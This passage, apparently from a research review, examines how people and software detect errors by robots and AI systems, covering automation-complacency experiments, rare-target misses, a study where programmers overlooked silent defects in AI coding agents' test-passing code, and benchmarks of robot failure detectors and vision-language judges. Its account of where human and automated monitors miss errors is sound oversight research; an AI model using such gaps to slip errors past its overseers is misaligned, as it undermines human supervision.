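Auditors who work separately can still get a bad estimate because, like backup programs, they tend to fail on the same difficult cases. Suppose there are 100 errors, 20 obvious and 80 subtle, and each of two auditors finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each will find about 26 errors, with about 17 in common, so together they will find about 35. The formula then gives a total of 40, so the auditors would think five errors remained when there were actually 65.

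Errors that neither auditor can see distort the estimate even more. If the records in the original example contained another 50 errors that left no sign, A and B would still find 30 and 20, with 12 in common. The estimate would still be 50, but the real total would be 100.

Vavelidou and colleagues tested Google's servers by running a set of programs with two kinds of check: their own comparison of repeated calculations, and the programs' built-in checks of the final output. Their method found 89 defective servers and the built-in checks found 64, with 58 in common, making 95 in all. Estimating the total from this overlap (89 × 64 / 58) gives about 98, which would mean that only about three remained undetected. But when Vavelidou and colleagues ran their check on a different set of programs, they found 11 more. Both of the original checks could find only the defects that the first set of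 programs triggered.

A second audit is therefore most useful when it uses different evidence. Two engineers who both reread the substation robot's vibration records might agree closely and still miss the roadworks. One of them would do better to compare the dates in the records with the council's list of road closures, or to put a sensor on the ground by the fence.

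## Experiments on people who monitor automated systems

Researchers can measure how often people overlook an automated system's errors by creating the errors themselves, so that they know how many there were. Nobody knows that number for a robot in service. Researchers can also change one condition at a time, such as the system's reliability or the amount of other work, and measure the effect. However, the setting is artificial, and the volunteers usually spend a few hours at most on the task and lose nothing if they miss an error.

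### Steady automation and divided attention

People often check an automated system less once they have found it reliable, which is known as automation complacency. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that this affects performance. Forty people each spent four half-hour sessions on a computer flight simulation. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

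For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures.

But when monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. They could evidently recognise a failure when they were looking, so "complacency" may be a harsh word for missing failures while doing three tasks. Someone with three tasks has to neglect something, and it is usually sensible to neglect the one that never seems to change. The participants also weren't simply trusting a good machine too much, because the constant condition included routines that were consistently poor.

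An operator with several robots must divide attention between screens. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 96 people monitored three automated displays that were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. They looked at all three about equally often and spotted failures about equally well on each. If the displays handle equal numbers of cases, 60% of the failures occur on the worst one, so an operator who knew this would do better to watch it more closely. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people tend to trust a group of displays as a single system. A robot with a failing sensor might therefore get no more attention than the working robots.

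Participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A person can examine a false alarm on the screen and reject it, but has to find a missed item without a prompt from the machine. Participants also detected fewer failures overall when their workload was high, which fits the 1993 result.

These displays failed often, whereas a good industrial robot might run for days without an error. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021) came closer to that reliability in *Near-Perfect Automation*. They asked 73 people to monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made only two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34% of participants correctly identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. Each person had only one chance to catch each error, so the 34% has a margin of error of about 11 points, but the whole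 range is below half.

Participants who missed the failures trusted the system more afterwards, while those who detected them trusted it less. An overlooked error looks like another success, so an operator may grow more confident in a robot that labels pipes either because it has made no mistakes or because the operator has missed them.

A system that fails more often can keep people more alert. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) tested this with 48 drivers who were supposed to monitor a car's automatic emergency braking in a simulated suburb. It reports that drivers were more vigilant and handled a potentially fatal failure better when the brakes were less sensitive to threats. They did worse when more of the driving was automated. Making brakes less sensitive to keep drivers alert could still cause more harm through extra failures than the added vigilance prevents.

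People can rely on automated aids too much or too little. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) found that, in an air traffic control task, people with a decision aid were more accurate than people without one when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants on the underuse of good advice, found that people use diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful. Telling operators to trust their machines less could therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

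### When every check passes

Most of these participants knew that they were watching for failures. Software developers who use AI agents, programs that write and edit code on request, are in a different position because the code may already have passed automated tests. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people who each used such an agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had an obvious defect that made the tests fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, the tests passed despite a "silent" defect, such as an ignored requirement.

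Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The instructions stated that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants still rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The participants' behaviour was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the silent defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they fixed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect rather than finding it.

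Seeing an obvious defect seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for this. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after an obvious one than on those that came before.

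A programming agent is in some ways easier to supervise than a remote robot. The participants could read every line of code and run their own tests, whereas the operator of the glovebox robot cannot pick up the pipe. But the participants had only just started using the agent, while an operator may have watched the same robot succeed for months.

### Noticing that a machine has got worse

An operator may also need to notice when a machine that has always made some errors starts making more. For example, a camera lens may slowly get dirty, or the waste may start to include objects that the software handles badly. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed how large a decline in reliability has to be before people report it.

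The data came from an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers, in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. Each person completed 12 scenarios, each of which began with a training phase, normally of 60 screens, in which the aid was right either 75% or 90% of the time. Over the next 100 screens, its reliability either stayed the same or was 5 or 10 percentage points lower, with no announcement of the change. The aid's errors were false alarms in some scenarios and missed scratches in others. Participants checked the aid's individual answers and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that it had become less reliable.

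Tan and colleagues counted how many people had pressed the button after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 screens. They then fitted a curve of the form

probability of a report = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × loss)),

where the loss is the fall in reliability in percentage points. The number a sets how readily people report a failure when nothing has changed, and b sets how strongly they respond to a real loss. The detection threshold is the loss at which the probability of a report reaches 50%. That happens when a + b × loss is zero, so the threshold equals −a/b.

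After 100 screens with an aid that started at 90%, a was −2.359 and b was 0.514, which gives a threshold of 2.359/0.514, or 4.59 points. With an aid that started at 75%, the threshold was 2.52 points. The lower threshold could mean that people notice a decline more easily in a poor aid than in a good one, or that they are more likely to report a decline even when there is none. The same curves also give the probability of a report when reliability had not changed. The table shows the results for a typical participant, calculated from the published values of a and b.

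| Fall in reliability | Reported within 100 screens, aid started at 75% | Reported within 100 screens, aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People using the 75% aid were more likely to press the button in every situation except the largest decline, including when nothing was wrong. A 5-point fall raised the probability of a report by 37 percentage points with the 75% aid and by about 47 with the 90% aid. By that measure, people distinguished a real decline from no decline better with the more reliable aid, even though their threshold for reporting was higher. A low threshold therefore does not by itself show good detection, because someone who pressed the button in every scenario would have the lowest threshold but would not be distinguishing declines from normal operation.

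The thresholds also fell as people watched for longer. For the 90% aid, the threshold fell from 15.67 points after 20 screens to 5.62 after 80. Part of this fall comes from the method, because a report counts towards every later total and people cannot take it back. False reports accumulate in the same way, and for the 75% aid they rose from about 2% after 20 screens to 31% after 100. Tan and colleagues did not find a statistically significant change in the effect of a given loss as monitoring continued. The 20-screen thresholds are also extrapolated, because they are far above 10 points, the largest loss anyone in the experiment saw.

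People differed widely in how readily they pressed the button. Under the fitted model, the threshold after 100 screens with the 90% aid would be about 0.9 points for someone one standard deviation more willing than average to report a failure, and about 8.3 points for someone one standard deviation less willing. A site that relied on one operator's judgement could have an operator of either kind.

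### Why a small decline is hard for anyone to see

Some of these mistakes come from chance variation in an aid's errors rather than from human inattention. An aid that is right 90% of the time should make about 10 errors in 100 cases, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. If its reliability falls to 85%, it should make about 15, with a slightly larger standard deviation. An aid that makes 13 errors could easily have either level of reliability.

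Even an observer who noticed every error, kept a perfect count and knew the original error rate would sometimes be wrong about whether accuracy had declined. If she reports a decline whenever she sees 13 or more errors in 100 cases, she will catch about 75% of declines to 85% accuracy, but she will also report a decline about 20% of the time when nothing has changed. If she waits for 16 errors, her false reports drop to 4%, but she catches only 43% of the declines. To catch 95% of them with only 5% false reports, she would need to watch about 470 cases.

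A fall from 75% to 70% is even harder to detect, because it adds 5 errors to an expected 25, and the usual variation is more than 4. This may explain why the participants were worse at telling a real decline from no decline with the 75% aid. Tan and colleagues take the higher threshold for the 90% aid as a sign that good early experience makes people attribute the first errors to chance. That conclusion is often correct when the aid is good and makes only a few extra errors.

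A change in the error rate is much harder to notice when a machine rarely fails. If a robot's error rate doubles from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the same ideal observer would need about 16,000 cases to notice it with the same accuracy. At 100 items a day, that would take more than five months. The observer would also have to recognise every error, which an operator looking through a clouded window cannot do.

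### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if it is in plain view. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools among other objects on a noisy background. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the Scientific American article *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe later described a similar experiment with X-ray images of luggage. Participants missed about 20% of the guns and knives when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when the same 20 were in 1,000 bags.

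Psychologists say that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they call something a target. Reviewing earlier work in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the effect to people becoming more reluctant to say "yes", rather than losing the ability to tell targets from other objects. This reluctance also reduces false alarms, so it can be sensible when missing a target does little harm, but not when the target is a contaminated pipe.

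*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security, and found that players were very bad at finding the rarest items. The game provided enough searches to study items too rare for an ordinary laboratory session, but people played it for fun.

Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues describe a road-hazard experiment in which people became more reluctant to report rare hazards only if they learned after each answer whether it was correct. After being told "correct, nothing there" many times in a row, people probably stop expecting hazards. An operator who gets reliable reports that the robot's work was fine could likewise stop expecting errors. If the operator gets no such reports, the laboratory results with feedback may overstate the effect, although a screen that always looks normal might also act as feedback.

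### Supervising from a distance

A remote operator often faces both difficulties, divided attention and rare errors. Of these experiments, the 2019 one by Foroughi and colleagues is the closest to one person supervising several robots. It suggests that when robots are added, each gets less of the operator's attention, and the operator may also not give extra attention to the one that needs it. But the experiment varied reliability and workload, not the delay or the width of the camera's view, so it cannot show how much those two factors add to the problem.

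Delayed or narrow video probably does the most harm when an operator has to compare things to notice an error. If video of a robot arm arrives two seconds late, the operator cannot easily tell whether the arm made a wrong movement or he is seeing an earlier one. With a narrow view, he may see the gripper but not the label on the container beside it. Operators can still miss errors with a fuller display. In Pagliara and colleagues' bolting trial, an experienced operator did not know that the arm had hit itself.

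A wider picture also takes longer to search. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* gives the example of operators of unmanned underwater vehicles, who must find objects such as seabed mines on a control display. People may miss a target because they never look at the part of the picture that contains it. By some estimates, this accounts for 24% to 36% of the tumours missed on breast X-rays. The experimenters instead showed parts of an image one after another in quick succession, and people searched more accurately.

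That method could suit a robot's recorded survey better than live control, because the operator can look through the pictures after the robot has moved on. It would not help with the mislabelled pipe behind the clouded window.

People do not always use the evidence they look at. Research on automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated aid's advice, has found that people sometimes check too little, explain away information that contradicts the aid, or look at that information without taking it in. A larger screen would help only with the first problem, and only if the operator used it. Enbridge's staff in Edmonton had the information they needed on their screens and mostly explained it away.

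### Remedies that researchers have tried

Giving people less to do is the remedy with the most direct support. The 1993 participants caught failures well when they had nothing else to do, and the 2019 participants did better under a low workload. But the 1993 sessions lasted half an hour, and an operator who only watches one robot for an eight-hour shift might get bored. A company might also reasonably doubt that a robot is worth using if someone has to watch it full time.

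Tan and colleagues recommend displays that summarise an automated aid's past performance and show trends, so that people can see scattered errors as part of a pattern. Their experiment did not test such a display. One should help people keep track of how many errors there were in the last 470 cases, which is hard to remember, but it would not help with errors that nobody had recognised, because those would not be counted.

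Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested planted errors more directly in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among rotated Ls. In the ordinary version, 10% of 250 screens contained a T, and the students got no feedback on their answers. In a second version, the experimenters mixed in 50 extra screens, all with a T, and showed the students where it was after they answered. In a third, they put 50 extra screens together in the middle, half of them with a T. Both additions helped the students find more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, with no significant increase in false alarms.

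The students also took longer to decide that there was no T, about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. This suggested that they were searching more thoroughly, but in a later eye-tracking experiment, the planted letters did not change how many items people inspected. Instead, they drew people's eyes towards items that looked like the letters they had been finding. When Becker and colleagues had people search for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted ones.

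For a robot operator, this means planted errors would have to resemble real ones. A site could show the operator old pictures of contaminated pipes labelled "scrap metal" and see whether he objected. That might make him better at catching mislabelled pipes, but it would do little to help him catch mistakes that nobody had thought to plant.

The number of planted errors needed could also be a problem. The 50 extra screens raised the share with a T from 10% to 25%. If a robot makes one error in 1,000 cases, a site would have to add about 110 planted errors to every 1,000 real cases just to raise the error rate to 10%. Smaller numbers might still help, but this experiment does not show how much. A team that planted errors in a live display would have to make sure that the operator did not dismiss a real one as another test.

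Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener when one was a test. Its main purpose is to train screeners and measure their performance. Planting errors at a robot site would similarly provide an estimate of how many errors of the same kind the operator misses.

Many other ideas for helping people find rare targets have failed, and Becker and colleagues list several. Using an eye tracker to show people which parts of a picture they had not looked at did not make them search more thoroughly. Filming them improved their detection in general but did not reduce the extra misses that came with rarity. Neither making them wait before answering nor splitting the picture in half removed these extra misses. Experiments in which two people searched the same pictures have given mixed results. Eckhardt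 and Lee's work on backup programs makes this less surprising, because two people can find the same pictures difficult.

One change of instructions did remove the effect completely. The experimenters asked people to choose the item that looked most like a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But this produces a suspect in every picture, and the effect came back when another team asked people to decide whether their suspect was a real target. A nuclear site might avoid this problem by having the operator pick the most suspicious item from each batch and using a radiation detector for the second decision, though neither experiment tested that arrangement.

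Researchers have also tried giving people false feedback about their performance. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports success with both approaches in its title, and Caruso and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which false reports of missed targets made people more willing to say "yes". In a breast-screening task, exaggerated feedback about misses made people report targets too readily. Operators would also probably stop believing a company's feedback if it regularly lied to them about their mistakes.

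Explanations might help if they let a person check one step of the machine's reasoning separately. In a simulated air traffic control experiment with 192 participants, one part of the automation highlighted aircraft on conflicting paths and another resolved the conflicts. When only conflict resolution failed, participants with the highlighting noticed about 24 seconds faster than those without it, and fewer of them missed the failure. The highlighting helped because it was still correct. If a glovebox robot misidentified an object as scrap metal and gave that as its reason for choosing the scrap container, the explanation would repeat the error. A picture of the object with the doubtful area marked would at least give the operator a way to check the identification.

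Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Awareness to Intent* that most driving research has concerned requests for the driver to take over, and that researchers have done much less on how to help a driver when the car misses a hazard and so gives no warning or takeover request.

It might be possible to monitor the operator as well as the robot. In the near-perfect automation experiment, people who detected the failures spent longer looking at the central sensor feed, and Foroughi and colleagues recommend measuring operators' attention in real time so that a system can offer help. Dissanayake and colleagues give reasons for caution. Their participants' eye movements differed between tasks with resolved and unresolved silent defects, but the difference was not reliable when they compared the same person's successes and failures. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not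 distinguish them either. The time a person spent on the task was a better guide, but a slow operator may be checking carefully, having trouble with the controls or distracted.

### Do students stand for trained operators?

Much of this evidence comes from people with little training. Becker and colleagues recruited undergraduates who took part for course credit, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were aged 19 to 35 and mostly had intermediate skills. Nuclear operators know their equipment and have strong reasons to care about the result, so one might expect them to do much better.

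Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but programming knowledge clearly could help someone find a defect. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same is true of robots, experience of the plant and its waste may matter more than hours spent supervising robots.

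Training does not seem to protect people from the effect of rarity. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners also missed more threats when threats were rare. Another team tested a hospital breast-screening service by adding 100 cases, half of them with cancer, to its normal work at a rate of one or two a week. Becker and colleagues cite this work as evidence that radiologists are susceptible too. The hospital study is especially relevant to remote operators because the radiologists were doing their real jobs, with patients' lives at stake. Professionals may still have a much lower baseline miss rate than students, so the laboratory figures are better evidence that rarity increases misses than of how many errors an experienced operator would miss.

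The length of the experiments probably matters as much as the choice of participants. Participants cannot develop in 40 minutes the trust that builds over years, and people who have signed up for an experiment may expect something to go wrong. Tan and colleagues' participants had a button for reporting a decline and knew they were supposed to use it. Real operators might therefore do worse than the volunteers, but they can also talk to colleagues, look back through the records and call for an inspection, which the volunteers could not. A proper test would have to follow trained operators through ordinary shifts for months and plant a few harmless errors, much as the hospital did with its extra cases.

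## Tests of software that detects a robot's errors

Software can check every movement a robot makes, without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. Some monitors apply rules written by engineers, such as a limit on speed or force. Engineers can't write a rule for every way a robot might drop a mug, so researchers also build detectors that learn from recordings of robots succeeding and failing. They test these detectors on cases where they already know whether the robot made an error.

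In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing detectors with their own, Hide-and-Seek. The detectors monitored three vision-language-action models, which are trained to turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Two, OpenVLA and π0, did simulated household tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. The third, π0.5, did a different set of simulated tasks and also controlled a real robot arm.

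Park and colleagues trained the detectors on some tasks and held out others for testing. The scores on these unseen tasks matter more for settings like the glovebox, where nobody knows what the next canister will contain.

### Choosing an alert threshold

A detector usually produces a score that rises when a run seems to be going wrong, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alert. Conformal prediction can set that threshold using only successful runs.

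Suppose a team records 99 successful runs and notes the highest score in each. The team wants at most 5% of future successful runs to cause a false alarm, so it sorts the 99 scores and uses the 95th smallest as the threshold. If the next successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions in the list. It will exceed the threshold only if it falls in one of the top five, which has a 5% chance.

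With n successful runs and a target false alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 runs and a 5% target, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95. A team with fewer than 19 runs cannot use a 5% target, because the position would exceed the number of runs.

This calculation uses no failed runs, so it does not limit how many failures the detector can miss. A detector that produced random numbers would also meet the 5% target, but it would catch only 5% of failures.

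The promised 5% false-alarm rate holds only if new runs resemble the recorded ones. If the team records its 99 runs through a clean glovebox window and the window then becomes clouded, far more than 5% of good runs may set off an alert. The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the team might have recorded, and the true rate for one particular set will usually be between 2% and 10%. The target applies to each run, so a robot that sorts 200 items a day could still cause 10 false alarms a day.

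Park and colleagues used a version whose threshold changes during the run, because scores vary more at some moments than at others even when the robot succeeds. They used 30% of the recorded successful runs to find the average score μ and the spread σ at each moment, and the other 70% to choose a multiplier h. The threshold at time t is μ(t) + h × σ(t).

Suppose the multiplier h is 1.5. At the start of a run, when successful runs average 0.05 with a spread of 0.02, an alert requires a score of 0.08. Halfway through, when they average 0.2 with a spread of 0.1, it requires 0.35. The value of h comes from ranking runs, as in the example with 99 scores, but here each run is ranked by how many spreads its score rose above the average.

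For the unseen tasks, Park and colleagues had to set the threshold using successful runs from other tasks. They acknowledge that the condition about similar runs then holds only approximately, though they found that successful runs had similar scores in both groups. They averaged the results over false alarm targets of 15%, 20% and 25%. A detector with a 20% target could interrupt one in five successful runs, which would be hard to accept in daily work.

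Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that the detector caught and the share of successful runs in which it raised no alert. A detector that always raises an alert, or never does, scores 50%. A score of 83.5% could mean that the detector caught 87% of failures and gave false alarms on 20% of good runs, or that it caught 77% and gave false alarms on 10%. These two detectors would be quite different to work with, and a site could not tell from the score alone which one it had.

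### Looking for unfamiliar inputs

Some detectors look for out-of-distribution inputs, on the theory that a robot is more likely to fail in a situation unlike those where it succeeded. The versions that Park and colleagues tested examine the list of numbers that the robot's model calculates from the camera image while choosing a movement, rather than the image itself.

One version measures the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a new list lies from the average list, relative to the normal variation. If a number is usually about 10 and rarely differs from that by more than 2, a value of 16 counts as far away. The calculation also accounts for which numbers normally rise and fall together. Another version, called nearest neighbours, compares the new list with the most similar ones in its records. Park and colleagues also gave these detectors examples from failed runs, to match the information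 given to Hide-and-Seek.

The Mahalanobis detector's balanced accuracy with OpenVLA was 67.0% on familiar tasks and 51.3% on unseen ones, which is hardly better than chance. The detector is naturally weak here because everything about a new task is unfamiliar, including the parts that the robot does correctly. But on the simulated tasks with π0.5, the nearest-neighbours detector scored higher on unseen tasks (70.4%) than on familiar ones (53.5%).

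A familiar-looking input can also lead to a wrong answer. For a robot that has worked in an old glovebox for a few months, a blurred picture of a metal object would be among the most familiar inputs.

### Asking the same model several times

A detector can also have the robot's model propose a movement several times from the same image. Many models include some randomness, so the proposals differ. If ten proposals are nearly the same, the detector's uncertainty score is low. If five would send the arm left and five right, the score is higher. One common score is entropy, which is zero when all the proposals fall into one group of similar movements and 1 bit when they split evenly between two groups.

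Park and colleagues tested four detectors of this kind, using ten proposals at each step. On unseen tasks with OpenVLA, the detectors scored between 57.0% and 67.1%. With π0, they scored between 49.0% and 73.2%, but the top detector's score varied greatly between repeats of the experiment.

Disagreement among a robot's proposed movements is an imperfect sign of failure. A robot may have several good ways to reach round a cup, so its proposals can differ when nothing is wrong. It can also propose the same wrong movement ten times. Ten proposals take much longer to calculate than one, and Park and colleagues left these detectors out of their test on the real arm because they were too slow.

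Another option, which takes less computation, is to detect errors from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own movements. Four such measures, tested with OpenVLA, scored between 49% and 53%, no better than chance. Confidence is a poor guide because a network can be highly confident about inputs unlike its training data.

### Learning from signals inside the robot's model

The numbers inside a robot's model may differ between a run that is going well and one that is going badly. Hide-and-Seek feeds these numbers, step by step, into a small network with a memory, which produces a failure score between 0 and 1. Training takes about five minutes on one graphics card.

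The hard part of training an error detector is knowing which moments to label as errors. Recording whether a run succeeded is easy, but an expert has to review the video to mark when it went wrong. For example, a robot told to put a carrot in a bowl may pick it up correctly and then drop it next to the bowl. SAFE, an earlier detector, treats every moment of such a run as a failure, so its training data includes correct pickups labeled as mistakes.

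Hide-and-Seek compares only the highest score in a failed run with the highest score in a successful one. The training penalty is

max(0, m − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run),

where m is the gap that the researchers want between them. In the simulations, m was 1. If the failed run peaks at 0.9 and the successful run at 0.3, the penalty is 0.4. If the failed run peaks at 0.4 and the successful one at 0.5, the penalty is 1.1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty, which pushes up the score at whichever moment best distinguishes the failed run.

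A second penalty makes the score stay high after the failure begins. The program treats the largest jump in the score as the start of the failure and compares the average scores before and after it. Suppose the scores are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. The largest jump is to 0.7, the average before it is 0.13 and the average from then on is 0.75. The difference is larger than the required gap (0.2 or 0.5 in the simulations), so there is no penalty. This penalty worked badly on its own, because the largest jump means little until the network has learned something about failures. The program therefore applies only the first penalty for the first 50 rounds of training.

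When Park and colleagues gave every moment of a run the same label and kept the other settings unchanged, balanced accuracy fell by about 19 percentage points with both OpenVLA and π0.

The table gives the balanced accuracy of some of the detectors on unseen tasks.

| Detector | What it uses | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, simulated | π0.5, simulated | π0.5, real arm, "Cube" | π0.5, real arm, "Kitchen" |
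|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Unfamiliar inputs | 51.3% | 63.4% | 61.1% | 68.1% | 63.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | Unfamiliar inputs | 63.9% | 62.3% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| EigenScore | Repeated proposals | 67.1% | 61.3% | 56.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| SAFE (the better version) | Internal signals | 77.5% | 80.1% | 64.1% | 79.7% | 87.8% |
| Hide-and-Seek | Internal signals | 83.4% | 89.2% | 71.3% | 91.4% | 97.2% |

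Hide-and-Seek had the highest score in every column, but on the simulated tasks with π0.5 it beat nearest neighbours by less than a percentage point, which is well within the variation between repeats. SAFE did better on the real arm's familiar "Cube" tasks, scoring 99.2% to Hide-and-Seek's 96.6%. A company that had tested only those tasks would have chosen SAFE, but SAFE's score fell to 79.7% when the tasks changed.

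An alert is more useful if it comes before the robot has done any damage. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.2, a general-purpose AI model, to mark when each simulated failure began in the recorded videos. Hide-and-Seek's alerts came close to that moment. Lowering the threshold produces earlier alerts but more false alarms.

The researchers also calculated an accuracy score that gives less credit for late warnings. By that measure, Hide-and-Seek's results on the real arm's unseen tasks fell from 91.4% to 80.0% for "Cube" and from 97.2% to 87.6% for "Kitchen". Part of the decrease is unavoidable, because no detector can report that the arm has dropped a cube before the arm picks it up.

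A person watching the robot would notice most of the failures in the published examples. The arm fails to grip a tin, lets a coffee pot slip or bumps into a mug, and then gets stuck or drifts away. An observer would see nothing like this when the glovebox robot mislabels the pipe. The numbers inside its model might contain some trace of the blurred image, but a detector would need examples of that kind of mistake to learn to recognize the trace.

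### Using a second model as a judge

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can judge from pictures of a run whether the robot followed its instruction, without access to the inside of the robot's own model. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built to detect cases in which the robot does something sensible that is not what the instruction asked for. Of the errors in these tests, this is the most similar to the mislabelled pipe.

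To create such cases, Grislain and colleagues took recordings of successful runs and gave half of them the wrong instruction. For instance, a recording might show the robot turning a pink block to the right when the instruction is to turn it left. The wrong instruction always came from the same category of task as the correct one, which made the mismatch harder to spot. Every recording shows a successful run, so the judge cannot rely on hesitation or getting stuck as signs of an error.

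I-FailSense combines images from several moments of the run into one picture and gives it, along with the instruction, to PaliGemma 2, a fairly small vision-language model. Grislain and colleagues first retrained the model on matched and mismatched examples, then added three small classifiers that use activations from different depths inside the model. The final answer is a vote in which the model's answer counts twice and each classifier's counts once, so the classifiers change the final answer only if all three disagree with the model.

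The tests compared I-FailSense with three models with no special training for the task: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL and the original PaliGemma 2. The simulated test used pictures from one camera, and the test on recordings of real robots used an external camera and one on the gripper. The counts in the table were calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Judge | Simulated: mismatches caught | Simulated: good runs flagged | Real: mismatches caught | Real: good runs flagged |
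|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 of 97 (94%) | 80 of 106 (75%) | 131 of 138 (95%) | 109 of 138 (79%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 40 of 97 (41%) | 8 of 106 (8%) | 125 of 138 (91%) | 55 of 138 (40%) |
| PaliGemma 2 (original) | 33 of 97 (34%) | 43 of 106 (41%) | 39 of 138 (28%) | 35 of 138 (25%) |
| I-FailSense | 84 of 97 (87%) | 6 of 106 (6%) | 109 of 138 (79%) | 42 of 138 (30%) |

GPT-4o caught the most mismatches, but only because it classed nearly everything as a failure. I-FailSense was clearly the best in simulation. On the real recordings, I-FailSense was 74% accurate overall, slightly below Qwen2.5-VL's 75%, and wrongly flagged almost a third of the good runs.

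I-FailSense also needed examples from real robots to perform that well. When Grislain and colleagues trained its three classifiers only on simulated runs, it wrongly flagged 94 of the 138 good real runs. Real scenes have more clutter and more varied camera angles, so a site could not assume that software trained only in simulation would work in its own gloveboxes.

In a further test, I-FailSense caught 89% of 400 simulated failures, although most were physical mistakes, such as dropped objects, which had not been part of its training. Earlier judges trained on physical mistakes had reached about 70%, but their test set was not public, so Grislain and colleagues built their own by the same procedure. The 89% means little without a false alarm rate, because the test contained no successful runs and a judge that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%.

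A judge that needs pictures from the whole run can assess it only at the end. That may be early enough to take a pipe back out of the scrap container, but it is too late to stop the arm from cutting the pipe up. Park and colleagues tested a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, as a judge during the run. It took 2.3 seconds per step and had a balanced accuracy of 71.2%, compared with a thousandth of a second and 84.3% for Hide-and-Seek.

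That comparison may understate the judge's accuracy, because Park and colleagues classified a run as a failure if the judge reported a failure at any moment. Suppose the judge is wrong about 2% of the images from a good run, and its mistakes are independent. Over 50 images, it has a 64% chance of reporting at least one failure. Requiring several reports in a row would probably reduce false alarms but delay warnings.

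These results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 could judge. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Qwen3-VL-8B is small enough to run on one graphics card. A better model might recognise more objects and follow movements more accurately. It would still have trouble with the glovebox pipe, because the robot is instructed to put scrap metal in the scrap container, and the pipe it puts there looks like scrap metal in the pictures.

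### Revising a robot's description of an object

Many robots keep a record of the objects they have seen, so a wrong label can cause trouble long after the robot has left. *Remember with Confidence* (Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone, 2026) presents UQ-DAAAM, an MIT system that looks for doubtful descriptions and revises them. It builds on DAAAM, an earlier system that maps a robot's surroundings in three dimensions and uses a vision-language model to describe each object. DAAAM treats these descriptions as correct, so a wrong description based on poor pictures can stay in the map.

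UQ-DAAAM has the model describe each object from three different pictures. The model described one chimney as a security camera in one picture and a squirrel in another. The system turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and can be pictured as an arrow. Descriptions with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The system then measures how much space the arrows span, which is greater when the descriptions differ in meaning.

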